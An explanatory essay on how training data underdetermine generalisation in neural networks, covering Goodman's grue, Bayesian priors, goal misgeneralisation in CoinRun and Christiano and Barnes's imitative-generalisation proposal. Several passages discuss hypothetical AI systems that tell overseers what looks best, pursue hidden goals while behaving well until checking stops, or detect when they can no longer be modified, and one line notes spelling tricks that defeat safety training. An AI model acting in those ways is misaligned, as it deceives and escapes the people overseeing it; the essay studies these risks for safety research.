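# Human judgements of natural extrapolation as a guide to how AI systems generalise

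## Why training data do not settle how a model generalises

Generalisation is what a trained model does on inputs that were not in its training data. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. People train networks to handle inputs beyond those examples, such as future email for a spam filter or questions that a chatbot's makers never wrote down.

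Training examples never determine the answers on new inputs, because many rules agree on every example and disagree elsewhere. Something else has to select among these rules, and at present the selection is mostly a by-product of how engineers build and train the network. Another option is to ask people which way of extending the examples seems natural or plausible, then fit the model to their answers. Whether this would be an improvement depends on what selects the rule now and on what sort of question the model has to answer.

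Most of the worry concerns out-of-distribution inputs, meaning ones that differ in kind from the training data and not only in detail. A filter trained on one firm's email will probably work on another firm's, but its training leaves much more open about how it will handle the transcript of a phone call.

### Many rules fit the same examples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, say the start of 2036, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first generalisation implies that an emerald dug up in 2040 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

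Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date. If "grue" is taken as basic, along with "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, otherwise green), then "green" must be defined with a date: a thing is green if it is grue and observed before 2036, or bleen and not observed before then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox points to the need to distinguish predicates that one may project onto new cases from those that one may not. Goodman based this distinction on entrenchment. People have successfully projected "green" onto new cases many times, and they have no such history with "grue". The puzzle matters for this report because Goodman's solution appeals to human practice.

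A more common suggestion is to take the simplest rule that fits the data. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that this only replaces the problem of choosing a rule with that of choosing a measure of simplicity. Simplicity can be measured by the length of a rule's shortest description in some language. But given any finite set of rules that fit a finite body of data, one can choose a language that ranks them in any order of simplicity. Switching languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, so enough data will eventually outweigh the choice of language, but the data one has may not be enough.

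Under the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning method averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). A method does better than chance only when its built-in biases suit the problems it is given.

Such preferences are usually called inductive bias, which means whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. The term is neutral, since a learner without any bias could not generalise at all. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Someone learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Two learners can guess differently without either misreading the evidence. One guesses "3,4 -> 5", continuing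 along the number line. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3", because that string has more characters in common with the original.

### Bayes' rule and four numbers

Probability theory can separate the contribution of the data from that of the learner. Suppose a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. It picks four accepted numbers at random, allowing repeats, and gets 16, 8, 2 and 64. Does it also accept 32? The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum gave people puzzles like this in the 1990s.

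Each candidate rule gets a prior, which is its probability before anyone sees the data. It also has a likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that rule is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the probability after the data, the posterior:

P(rule | data) = P(data | rule) × P(rule) / P(data)

The denominator in Bayes' rule just makes the posteriors add up to one. There are fifty even numbers from 1 to 100, so if the rule is "even numbers", each particular draw has probability 1/50. If the rule is "powers of two", which has six members when 1 is left out, the probability is 1/6. After four draws that are all powers of two, the likelihoods favour "powers of two" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1, because four even numbers drawn at random are very unlikely to all be powers of two.

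The third candidate is "powers of two except 32". It has only five members, so the data are about twice as probable under it as under "powers of two", a ratio of (6/5)^4. Nearly everyone finds this rule absurd, but nothing in the four numbers counts against it, so only a prior can rule it out. The table compares the results when all three rules have equal prior probability with the results when the exception has a hundredth of the prior probability of each of the others.

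| Rule | Members | Likelihood of the four draws | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, exception at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | 33% | 98% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 67% | 2% |

The probability that the program accepts 32 is the sum of the posteriors of the rules that contain it, which the tutorial *The Number Game & the Size Principle* compares to a weighted vote. With the same data, this probability is about 33 per cent under equal priors and 98 per cent under the other set.

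More draws would help if the program picked the numbers from among those it accepts. If 32 never turned up, the rule that excludes 32 would gain a factor of 6/5 with every number, and after twenty-six draws it would overtake even from a hundred to one behind. But if somebody chose the numbers for unrelated reasons and the program merely marked each one "yes", all three rules would predict the four yeses with certainty, and their likelihoods would be equal. The Gureckis Lab's interactive version of the game lets users switch between these two assumptions, called strong and weak sampling. Much machine learning resembles weak sampling, with labels attached to whatever inputs someone happened to collect. The grue problem does too, since no number of emeralds examined before 2036 will separate grue from green.

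In the number game, people tend to generalise by similarity when they have few examples and move towards a definite rule as they see more. The University of Edinburgh's *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9* explains that Tenenbaum's model produces both patterns with one mechanism, although they look like two ways of thinking. After the single example 16, "powers of two" leads "even numbers" by only about 8 to 1 and many other rules are still in play, so averaging over them gives blurry, similarity-like predictions. After four numbers, one rule has nearly all the weight. The model works because its priors resemble the human prior, which people express in their judgements of plausibility.

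### What plays the prior's part in a neural network

A neural network's architecture, optimiser, pretraining data and fine-tuning data make it more likely to learn some rules than others, even though no engineer writes a list of rules and probabilities into it.

Architecture is the layout of the formula, fixed before training starts. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list several layouts and the assumption each builds in. Convolution, for instance, applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Goyal and Bengio describe such structure as "training data in disguise", since a network without it can often compensate with more examples.

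Small changes to a model's architecture can matter. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard fixed curve through which each unit of a language model passes its signal with curves tuned to one dataset. They then froze the tuned curves, 128 numbers in all, and trained new models with them. Across more than 6,000 models, tuned curves helped on all seven datasets of text, code and mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language. The benefit vanished when the researchers tuned the curves on text with its words in random order, so the curves must have captured something about structure. The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, and the effect may shrink in larger ones.

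Networks also seem to favour simplicity before training. Goldblum and colleagues measured the simplicity of a number sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, strongly favoured simple sequences, that its larger versions did so more strongly, and that even untrained networks of the same design favoured them. Real datasets are also far simpler than random ones, so this bias partly explains how learning works despite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not explain why the simple rule should be the one the designers wanted.

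A network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data, and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, affects which of them it reaches as well as how fast it trains. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in succession, from the same starting weights but with three different optimisers. The networks trained with one of these, Shampoo, forgot less of the earlier tasks and represented what they had learned in fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues offer this as an illustration more than as proof, and it is little evidence of which optimiser would bring a large model closer to human expectations.

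For language models, pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) probably does more to shape how they generalise than either. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch, including biases towards rule-like behaviour that many researchers once thought required built-in symbols. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate among linguists, compares the biases of large networks to soft Bayesian priors, which make some hypotheses harder to reach without forbidding them. It cites an experiment in which language models learned English more easily than every tested "impossible" variant, with grammar unlike that of any human language. The paper notes that this does not mean models share all of people's biases.

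Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Roughly, what the model learned in pretraining acts as the prior, and the new examples act as the data. There are far fewer examples than in pretraining, so they rule out fewer ways of generalising. The results can be surprising, as with emergent misalignment, where a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

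### Rules and exemplars

Even if a network's preferences are not written down anywhere, researchers can measure them from its choices. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, do this with a method from cognitive psychology. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both labelled "fep", and must then decide what to call a green circle.

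Someone who generalises by rule looks for the fewest features that explain the labels. Colour alone is enough here, so this person calls the green circle a dax, which Dasgupta and colleagues describe as the typical human answer. Someone who generalises by exemplar compares the new object with remembered ones on all features. The green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so this person might choose either label.

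To separate this from a preference for colour or shape, the experiment has two more conditions. One omits the purple diamond, so that colour and shape predict the labels equally well, and any departure from chance shows which feature the learner finds easier. People tend to go by shape here, and would call the green circle a fep. The other condition omits the purple circle, so that no circle appears in training and the green circle should be called a dax whether the learner generalises from the rule or from exemplars. The measure of exemplar-based generalisation is accuracy in this last condition minus accuracy with all three objects present. For a pure rule-follower the difference is zero, because the purple circle fits the rule and including it should not change how the learner labels the green circle.

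Exposure to an irrelevant feature during training strongly affected how the networks that Dasgupta and colleagues tested generalised. In one test, a small network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". Accuracy on the combination missing from training was 84 per cent when no training review contained the word, and 30 per cent when it appeared only in reviews of one kind. In another test, classifiers learned to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Removing all the blond women from the training data raised accuracy on blond men from 60 to 75 per cent, and network size made no difference. Generalising by a firm rule is not always better, though, since the rule goes wrong where there are many exceptions.

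In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer can use information stored in its weights during training or information in its context, the text it is given at the time of use. In small transformers trained on artificial data, generalisation from the weights was entirely rule-based and generalisation from context entirely exemplar-based. In a language model with 70 billion weights, generalisation from context was partly rule-based, while a version with 1 billion weights showed little or no rule-based generalisation from context. Chan and colleagues suspect that natural language is full of sparse, rule-like structure that only larger models learn. In support of this, they found that a small transformer could generalise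 by rule from context if it was trained on problems that required it.

These results are from 2022, on models that are now very old. Later work has mostly asked what produces the difference, and the variety of the training data is a recurring factor. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained models on a task with a definite rule, using data in which particular words tended to occupy particular roles, then reversed the roles in the test. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed when the association in training had been perfect. Models with a larger vocabulary had learned the rule and did well however strong the association had been. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports a related finding by Kawata and colleagues that, as the training data became more diverse, a transformer switched abruptly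 from a shortcut based on position to a mechanism that generalises.

How long a model is trained also matters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes models trained on sequences from a limited number of random processes. When that number was intermediate, a model could at first generalise to new processes, then lose that ability as it memorised the ones in its training set. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found that very small transformers fell back on memorisation regardless of how the information in context reached them, in line with the earlier result.

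All this evidence comes from artificial tasks that are far removed from commercial language models. Griffiths and colleagues see the largest models as much closer to human, rule-like generalisation than earlier networks were. But as of 2025, a change of capitalisation, which would not mislead a person who understood the safety rule, could still lead a model to answer a dangerous request unsafely, as could changes of spelling or tone.

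### The coin and the end of the level

The bad generalisations discussed so far have been wrong labels, but a system that acts can also generalise badly by competently pursuing the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure generalisation. The player starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

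Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

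It can be hard to detect from a success rate alone. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin on 59 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it on 55.5 per cent. Most of the trained agent's score seems to be luck, because coins often lie in the agent's way.

The same failure occurred in other games. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner during training, the agent went to the corner. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape.

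One remedy is to break the coincidence in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. The remedy also requires someone to have thought of the coincidence. A designer who suspects that the agent has learned to "go right" can move the coin, but nobody can list all the features that happen to go together in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet.

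*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods meant to prevent goal misgeneralisation, and still finds capable agents that pursue the substitute goal on levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals recommend the same best behaviour throughout training, reward on the training levels cannot rule out an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. How often this happens depends on the inductive biases, and for large models it is an empirical question.

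### Factual questions and questions of meaning

The yellow gem case shows more clearly than the others that misgeneralisation depends on what the designers wanted. Nothing in the maze determines whether the agent was wrong to go for the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was supposed to collect lines and not gems. If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success.

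Some questions, such as what colour the next emerald will be or whether a bridge will hold, have a right answer that does not depend on what people judge. People's sense of what is natural is only evidence about the answer, and its quality depends on how well that sense fits the subject. There is some reason to expect a good fit in everyday matters. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. But it is hard to see how that would have prepared anyone for protein chemistry. If people's prior is wrong about a subject, a model that copies it will be wrong too, and a network with a prior unlike ours might do better.

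Other questions are about meaning, such as whether a chocolate coin counts as a coin, or whether "tidy my desk" covers throwing away the letters. The right answer depends on how people would extend a word, an instruction or a value, and there is no further fact behind their judgement for the model to discover. A network that extended "tidy" in a way the speaker would not accept would have got the instruction wrong, however elegant the extension. People may still disagree with one another, or change their minds on reflection, so it can be unclear whose judgement to use and when to ask for it.

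The same example can raise a question of fact or a question of meaning. In the number game, whether the program accepts 32 is a question of fact, because the program's code determines the answer. If a customer lists 16, 8, 2 and 64 as the sizes she wants and asks for "the rest of the set", the question is what she meant, and the oddity of leaving out 32 is excellent evidence that she wants it too. The distinction matters for any scheme that gives models a human prior, including imitative generalisation, the proposal to use people's judgements to generalise from training data to new cases. People are the right source on questions of meaning, but on questions of fact, relying on their judgements is justified only if they are shown to be more accurate than the network's.

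Many real requests contain both kinds of question. A doctor who asks a model for "the safest treatment" needs to know how often each drug causes bleeding, which surveys of people's intuitions cannot establish. She also needs the model to weigh a small risk of death against a large risk of nausea roughly as she and her patient would.

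## The theoretical case for giving models a human prior

In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in the blog post *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network to data relies on the wrong prior, and that this makes AI systems less safe as well as less efficient. In a second post, *Learning the prior*, he sketched a way of training that would use people's prior instead. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a critical exposition of both posts, treats a network's prior as essentially the same as its inductive biases, which is the easiest way to read Christiano.

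### Why a wrong prior might be dangerous

Let D be the labelled training data and D* the new cases that need answers. D might be several years of forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, and D* questions about the next decade. The usual method is to fit a network to D and run it on D*. The answers then depend partly on accidents of training, and there is no reason to think these accidents lead to what a sensible person would believe after studying all of D.

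Christiano thinks, for two reasons, that a poor prior will slow some AI systems down more than others. One could object that it will slow them all down equally, because if neural networks are the technology that works, people will use them to build both the systems that help us and the ones that don't.

A network trained on questions that people can check might have learned to answer accurately, or to give whatever answer would look best to its overseers. The two policies agree wherever the overseers can tell right from wrong, so the training data can't distinguish them, but they may differ on questions nobody can check. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, Christiano suspects that the second policy is simpler, because it deals only with information that people can verify. If so, a network's preference for simple rules would favour the second policy. It isn't obvious that he is right,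 since a good model of what people find convincing is itself complicated. Christiano also worried that AI systems seeking influence for their own ends could have a competitive advantage over helpful ones. They could exploit knowledge that nobody can check, while nobody would know how to train a helpful system to share that knowledge.

His other reason is that a network might follow a goal that only coincided with good prediction during training. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to predict well as long as people check its predictions and would alter it if the predictions were bad, but it loses that reason when the checking stops. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had also learned a goal that fitted its training levels, but it didn't understand that this goal differed from the intended one. A more capable system could understand the difference and behave well on purpose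 until it could safely stop.

Christiano's argument that training might produce such a system starts from a universal prior, which gives some probability to every possible computer program and more to shorter ones. Enough data will outweigh the choice between two such priors, as it does the choice of a language for measuring simplicity. When data is limited, though, a roundabout explanation can be more probable than a direct one. In an invented example, a programming language is so clumsy that the programmer has to type every character ten times, and an interpreter for a better language is 50 characters long. A 200-character program takes 2,000 keystrokes if written directly. Writing the interpreter first takes 500 keystrokes, and the program then takes only 200, for a total of 700. The version that begins by replacing the language is therefore shorter, which makes it the more probable hypothesis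 under the prior.

An intelligent reasoner could serve as the interpreter. It can work out which worlds are likely before seeing any data, for instance by ruling out those that contain no reasoners, so it has a better prior than a random program does. If such a reasoner can be specified in few enough characters, the universal prior will put most of its weight on programs that contain one, and how those programs generalise will depend on what the reasoner is trying to achieve. Christiano's remedy is to start with a prior so good that no reasoner inside the system could do better by using its own.

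Actual networks are very different from this, because training does not find them by going through all programs in order of length. Christiano thought it unclear how serious either problem is in practice, and he wanted a method that would be safe regardless.

### Learning the prior, step by step

No new method is needed when D is small. If D* is also small, one can hire a person to study D and then answer every question in D*. If D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate those answers and supply the rest. The person makes the step from D to D*, and the network handles only the kinds of input it met in training, because the sample and the remainder come from the same pool.

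The difficulty comes when D is too large for anyone to study. Christiano proposes compressing its lessons into Z, a body of background material that people can read. In the forecasting case, Z might be a few pages of assumptions, methods for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, gives a simplified version of the procedure, in four steps, and the name many people now use for it.

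1. People look at candidate versions of Z and judge how plausible each one is, without having studied D. A model learns to imitate these judgements, and its output is Prior(Z).
2. People look at a single input x together with a version of Z, and judge how likely each answer y would be if everything in Z were true. A second model, f, learns to imitate them. Its output is f(y|x,Z).
3. A search procedure looks for the version of Z with the highest value of

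   log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x,Z),

   where the sum runs over all the labelled examples (x, y) in D. As the search reaches new versions of Z, people judge some of these too, and both models train on the new judgements. The winner is Z*.
4. People read Z* and use it to label a random sample of D*. The final model learns to imitate these labels, then answers the rest of D*.

The formula in the third step is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the examples are independent given Z, the posterior probability of Z is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to each label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the denominator can be ignored because it is the same for every Z. So Z* is the account a person would find most probable after studying all of D, even though no person has done so and nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

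Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty. For example, Z might say that each case of a disease infects between two and three other people, with every value in that range equally likely. The first term then becomes a penalty for how far Z departs from what people believed beforehand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says it is hard to see how the procedures described so far could produce anything except a single best account, and it treats Z* as such an account.

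The model f learns only to match what people would answer if they took Z as true. The real labels in D affect only the choice of Z, so learning facts about diseases or elections doesn't help f, and those facts have to go into Z, where people can read them. This is the main advantage over the simpler idea of training a network to explain its predictions and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Nothing would force those explanations to match the computation that produced the predictions, whereas a version of Z scores well only if people can predict with it.

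Hardly anybody could say what probability they give to several pages of text, so Barnes suggests showing people two versions of Z, asking which is more plausible, and fitting the prior model to their choices. The same method works for answers. Pairwise comparisons suit the search because it depends only on how much more plausible one version is than another. But they measure large gaps poorly. If people chose each version in proportion to its probability, and one version were a million times as plausible as the other, a researcher would need about a million votes to see one for the less plausible version. Researchers could instead ask people to state the ratio, but their estimates would suffer from known faults of human judgement such as base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something was to begin with.

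### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name all the breeds. Every husky in D is on snow, but some in D* are on grass. A network can fit D equally well by learning that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. A person who had never heard of huskies would find the second rule absurd.

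Suppose that Z contains either the wolf rule or the snow rule, along with the same descriptions of other breeds. The numbers from here on are invented. Differences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose people find the wolf rule more plausible by 15 nats. If both rules fit the photographs equally well, the second term of the formula is the same for both, and the odds favour the wolf rule by e^15 to 1, or about 3.3 million to 1.

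The snow rule can overcome this disadvantage if it fits slightly better. Malamutes also look like wolves, so labellers who rely on the wolf rule will sometimes hesitate, whereas they can recognise white pixels at once. If the snow rule gives the correct label about 1.02 times the probability that the wolf rule does, it gains 0.02 nats per photograph. This gain adds up with every photograph, while people's distaste for the snow rule counts only once, as a penalty of 15 nats. The two rules are level at 750 photographs, and after 1,000 the snow rule has gained 20 nats and leads by 5, or about 148 to 1.

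A counterexample in D would matter far more than any of these small gains. Suppose D also contains a photograph of a husky on grass, to which the wolf rule gives the label "husky" a probability of 0.9 and the snow rule gives it 0.001. That photograph lowers the snow rule's log-likelihood by 6.8 nats relative to the wolf rule's, which is enough to put the wolf rule ahead again.

| Invented case | Prior favours | Fit favours | Winner |
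|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules fit equally well | Wolf rule by 15 nats | Neither | Wolf rule, 3.3 million to 1 |
| Snow rule fits 1,000 photographs slightly better | Wolf rule by 15 nats | Snow rule by 20 nats | Snow rule, 148 to 1 |
| The same, plus one husky on grass | Wolf rule by 15 nats | Snow rule by 13.2 nats | Wolf rule, 6 to 1 |

A human prior therefore helps most when the data provide little or no evidence about how to generalise. It offers less protection against a coincidence that holds throughout a large dataset and makes each prediction slightly easier. In this case, the problem might be avoided if Z included both the fact that a husky looks like a wolf and the fact that whoever took these photographs always found their huskies on snow. Such a version could fit D about as well as the snow rule does, and a labeller who had read it and then saw a husky on grass would know to disregard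 the part about the photographs. However, a search might not find this version.

Barnes admits that the scheme is unnecessary for labelling dogs, since one could give the labellers a guide to breeds or let them study D and make their own notes. It is meant for tasks where the connection between inputs and labels is too complicated to work out from a few examples. People have seen many animals and know how names for animals work, so their prior is good enough to rule out the snow rule. Their sense of plausibility is likely to be less reliable on the harder tasks.

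Critics of the scheme similarly argued that people are bad at assigning priors to even simple statements, which is why we need science. A defender can answer that science mostly supplies more data, and that scientists still use a prior whenever they prefer an elegant theory to the countless ugly ones that also fit the data. People who thought the network's prior was better than their own on some subject could adopt it. But they would need grounds for thinking so, and on a question of fact those grounds can only come from predictions that somebody has checked.

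### Searching for Z and putting it into words

The search for Z* has to be nearly as easy as fitting a network to D to compete with ordinary training, and it looks much harder. Ordinary training follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights improve the fit, but as Barnes points out, a long text has no gradient. The proposed remedy is to have people write versions of Z, or suggest changes to the current one, and train a model to imitate them. The search could then take small steps in the model's internal space. The second model, f, would also only need to be accurate for versions of Z close to the current one, which should make it easier to train. Nobody knows whether this would make the method competitive with ordinary training.

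Even if the search succeeded, the predictions would be only as good as those of a person who had read some notes. Someone who had practised on D for years would do better, and so might a network fitted to D directly. Christiano proposes letting Z grow to the size of a library and giving people help in using it. The help could be debate, in which two models argue about what Z implies for a given x, quoting short passages, and a person decides which is right. It could also be amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts, passes them to copies of a model and combines the answers. These models are networks too, so they would have to train on questions from D* as well as D. Otherwise the scheme would again depend on a network generalising from D to D*.

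Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. Explaining how to recognise a dog breed is much harder than showing someone a few examples, and a full description of what a vision network knows about images would be enormous. Diagrams would help with dog breeds, but it is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about protein folding.

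She therefore describes another form for Z, a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears, or that the last neuron indicates a husky. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together. People would judge how plausible the annotated network is, then use it to label photographs. Barnes imagines a blind labeller. If Z were only text, this person would have to calculate the edges of shapes by hand from a list of pixel values. With the annotated network, the labeller could run it, learn that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat are active, and conclude that the dog is probably a husky, without needing to understand how the ear detector works. The search could also start from a network already trained on D, which would contain useful detectors from the start.

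The notes might be false. A network that detects snow fits D just as well if somebody writes "husky detector" next to the relevant neuron, so the prior has to rule out the false note. A person inspecting the network could see that the "husky detector" fires whenever there is enough white in the picture, regardless of ears or tail, and would judge the note implausible. This requires people to understand the network well enough to notice the mismatch, and Barnes says it is unclear what kind of notes would make that possible for a large network.

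In this form the proposal comes close to Microscope AI, the researcher Chris Olah's idea that people could study what a network has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without running the network on the task. In a small precedent, a team at OpenAI learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with a tool it had built for viewing the insides of image networks. Christiano moved in the same direction about a year after his original post, when he wrote in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior* that Z* would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary, untrustworthy network. The *Notes* asks whether imitative generalisation then reduces to Microscope AI. If it does, its success depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks.

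### Judging a Z too large to read

A person needs only the relevant parts of Z to label one photograph, but the first term of the formula is the probability of Z as a whole. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubts that anyone knows how to get this probability from people when Z is large. The piece includes his exchanges with Rohin Shah and comments by Evan Hubinger, two other safety researchers.

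Irving treats Z as a network that can produce many statements, and asks how probable it is that all of them are true. He gives four paraphrases of the claim that a husky is a big, fluffy dog much like a wolf, and a fifth sentence about tomatoes usually being red. If each sentence has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four husky sentences are true is still about 0.9, because they are true or false together. The tomato sentence is unrelated, so including it lowers the probability that all five are true to about 0.8.

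The effect is large when there are many statements. A thousand independent statements that are each 99 per cent probable have a joint probability of about 4 in 100,000, whereas a thousand paraphrases of one such statement have a joint probability of about 99 per cent. The difference is about 10 nats, two thirds of the gap between the wolf rule and the snow rule. Nobody could detect it by asking people about the statements one at a time.

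Irving thinks the statements will not fall into separate groups, which would have let people judge just one from each. Networks that generate text usually have an internal space in which nearby points produce similar sentences, so small steps can lead from a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes, with each sentence closely related to the one before. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that produced such paths, including one that went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". This adds another difficulty, because a Z that asserts both a sentence and its negation has probability zero.

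People can judge complicated subjects, mostly by thinking about a few statements at once. Irving hopes that something similar might work here, so that one could calculate the probability of the whole from the probabilities of small groups of n statements. The *Notes* uses a four-sided die to show that this cannot be exactly right. Any two of the events "one or two", "one or three" and "one or four" happen together with probability 1/4, when the die shows one, and so do all three. If we replace "one or four" with "two or three", each pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can never happen together. A dishonest debater could therefore cite the figures for pairs to support a false claim about all three.

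Shah thought debate could handle this. Suppose one model assigns Z a probability of 10^-30, with 10^-13 for the first half and 10^-17 for the second half given the first. The other assigns Z 10^-24, because it gives the second half 10^-11. The models keep dividing the disputed part until they disagree about a single sentence, and a person settles that. Irving replied that this seemed to assume that the probability of the whole can be calculated from the probabilities of pairs of statements. Shah thought the main question was how a person would judge the final sentence, since they can't immediately judge it in light of all the others. He proposed handling that through further ordinary debate, in which the models may quote from a very long source. Irving answered that people may be able to judge some debates and not others, and that neither he nor Shah could say what the transcript of this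 one would look like.

They also disagreed about whether more capable models would eventually find the places where an approximation fails. Irving compared the problem to rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Some calculations have a proven limit on the error, so no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. A similar limit on the error from judging a few statements at a time would let designers build in a safety margin. But someone would have to find that limit first, and Irving left open the possibility that the whole scheme fails.

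Hubinger suggests checking debaters for consistency by letting each point out what the other would have said on a different question. Irving had borrowed an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who claims that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to price, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A model could argue for both policies in separate debates without contradicting itself in either. Hubinger's method would catch this inconsistency, but he concedes that it wouldn't catch one spread over so many statements that nobody can show it to a person.

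### What the final network still contributes

The model that people end up using is still a neural network with its own inductive biases. Two architectures trained on the same labelled sample of D* would disagree on some of the remaining questions, and people's beliefs could not account for the difference. So the claim that the generalisation now comes entirely from people is too strong. Christiano's defence is that he meant generalisation from one kind of input to another. Within a single kind, networks usually do well on average.

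A model can perform well on average and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Suppose people label 1,000 questions for training, and the model then answers 10,000 more from the same pool. If each answer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 training answers is catastrophic, but about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the next 10,000 is. This can happen even if the model cannot detect whether it is in training.

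Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network make a mistake, would also remain. Christiano accepted that an image classifier trained by his method would be as vulnerable to them as existing ones, which also learn from human labels. In his view, the method turns a harder problem into a familiar one. Without it, nobody could say what the right behaviour on D* was, so there was nothing to test against. Once people can label D*, engineers can look for failures and train the model not to repeat them.

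That is a reasonable answer to ordinary mistakes but a weaker one to the danger of hidden goals, which was half of the original motivation. In a newsletter from the time, quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Shah wrote that a system with an incentive to generalise as people do might still want power and answer as people would only to get it. *Notes* agrees and adds that, in practice, the sample and the remainder never come from exactly the same pool. For example, the final model answers its questions later than it was trained, and a capable system might be able to tell when nobody can modify it any more.

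### From argument to experiment

These arguments show that if people's judgements are sound, the models imitate them well and the search succeeds, then Z* is what a person would have concluded from D. Counterexamples such as the die can also conclusively rule out a shortcut. But no argument can establish how often a network learns the snow rule, or whether finding Z* is practical. Barnes called her account more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and said on a podcast in 2021 that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work".

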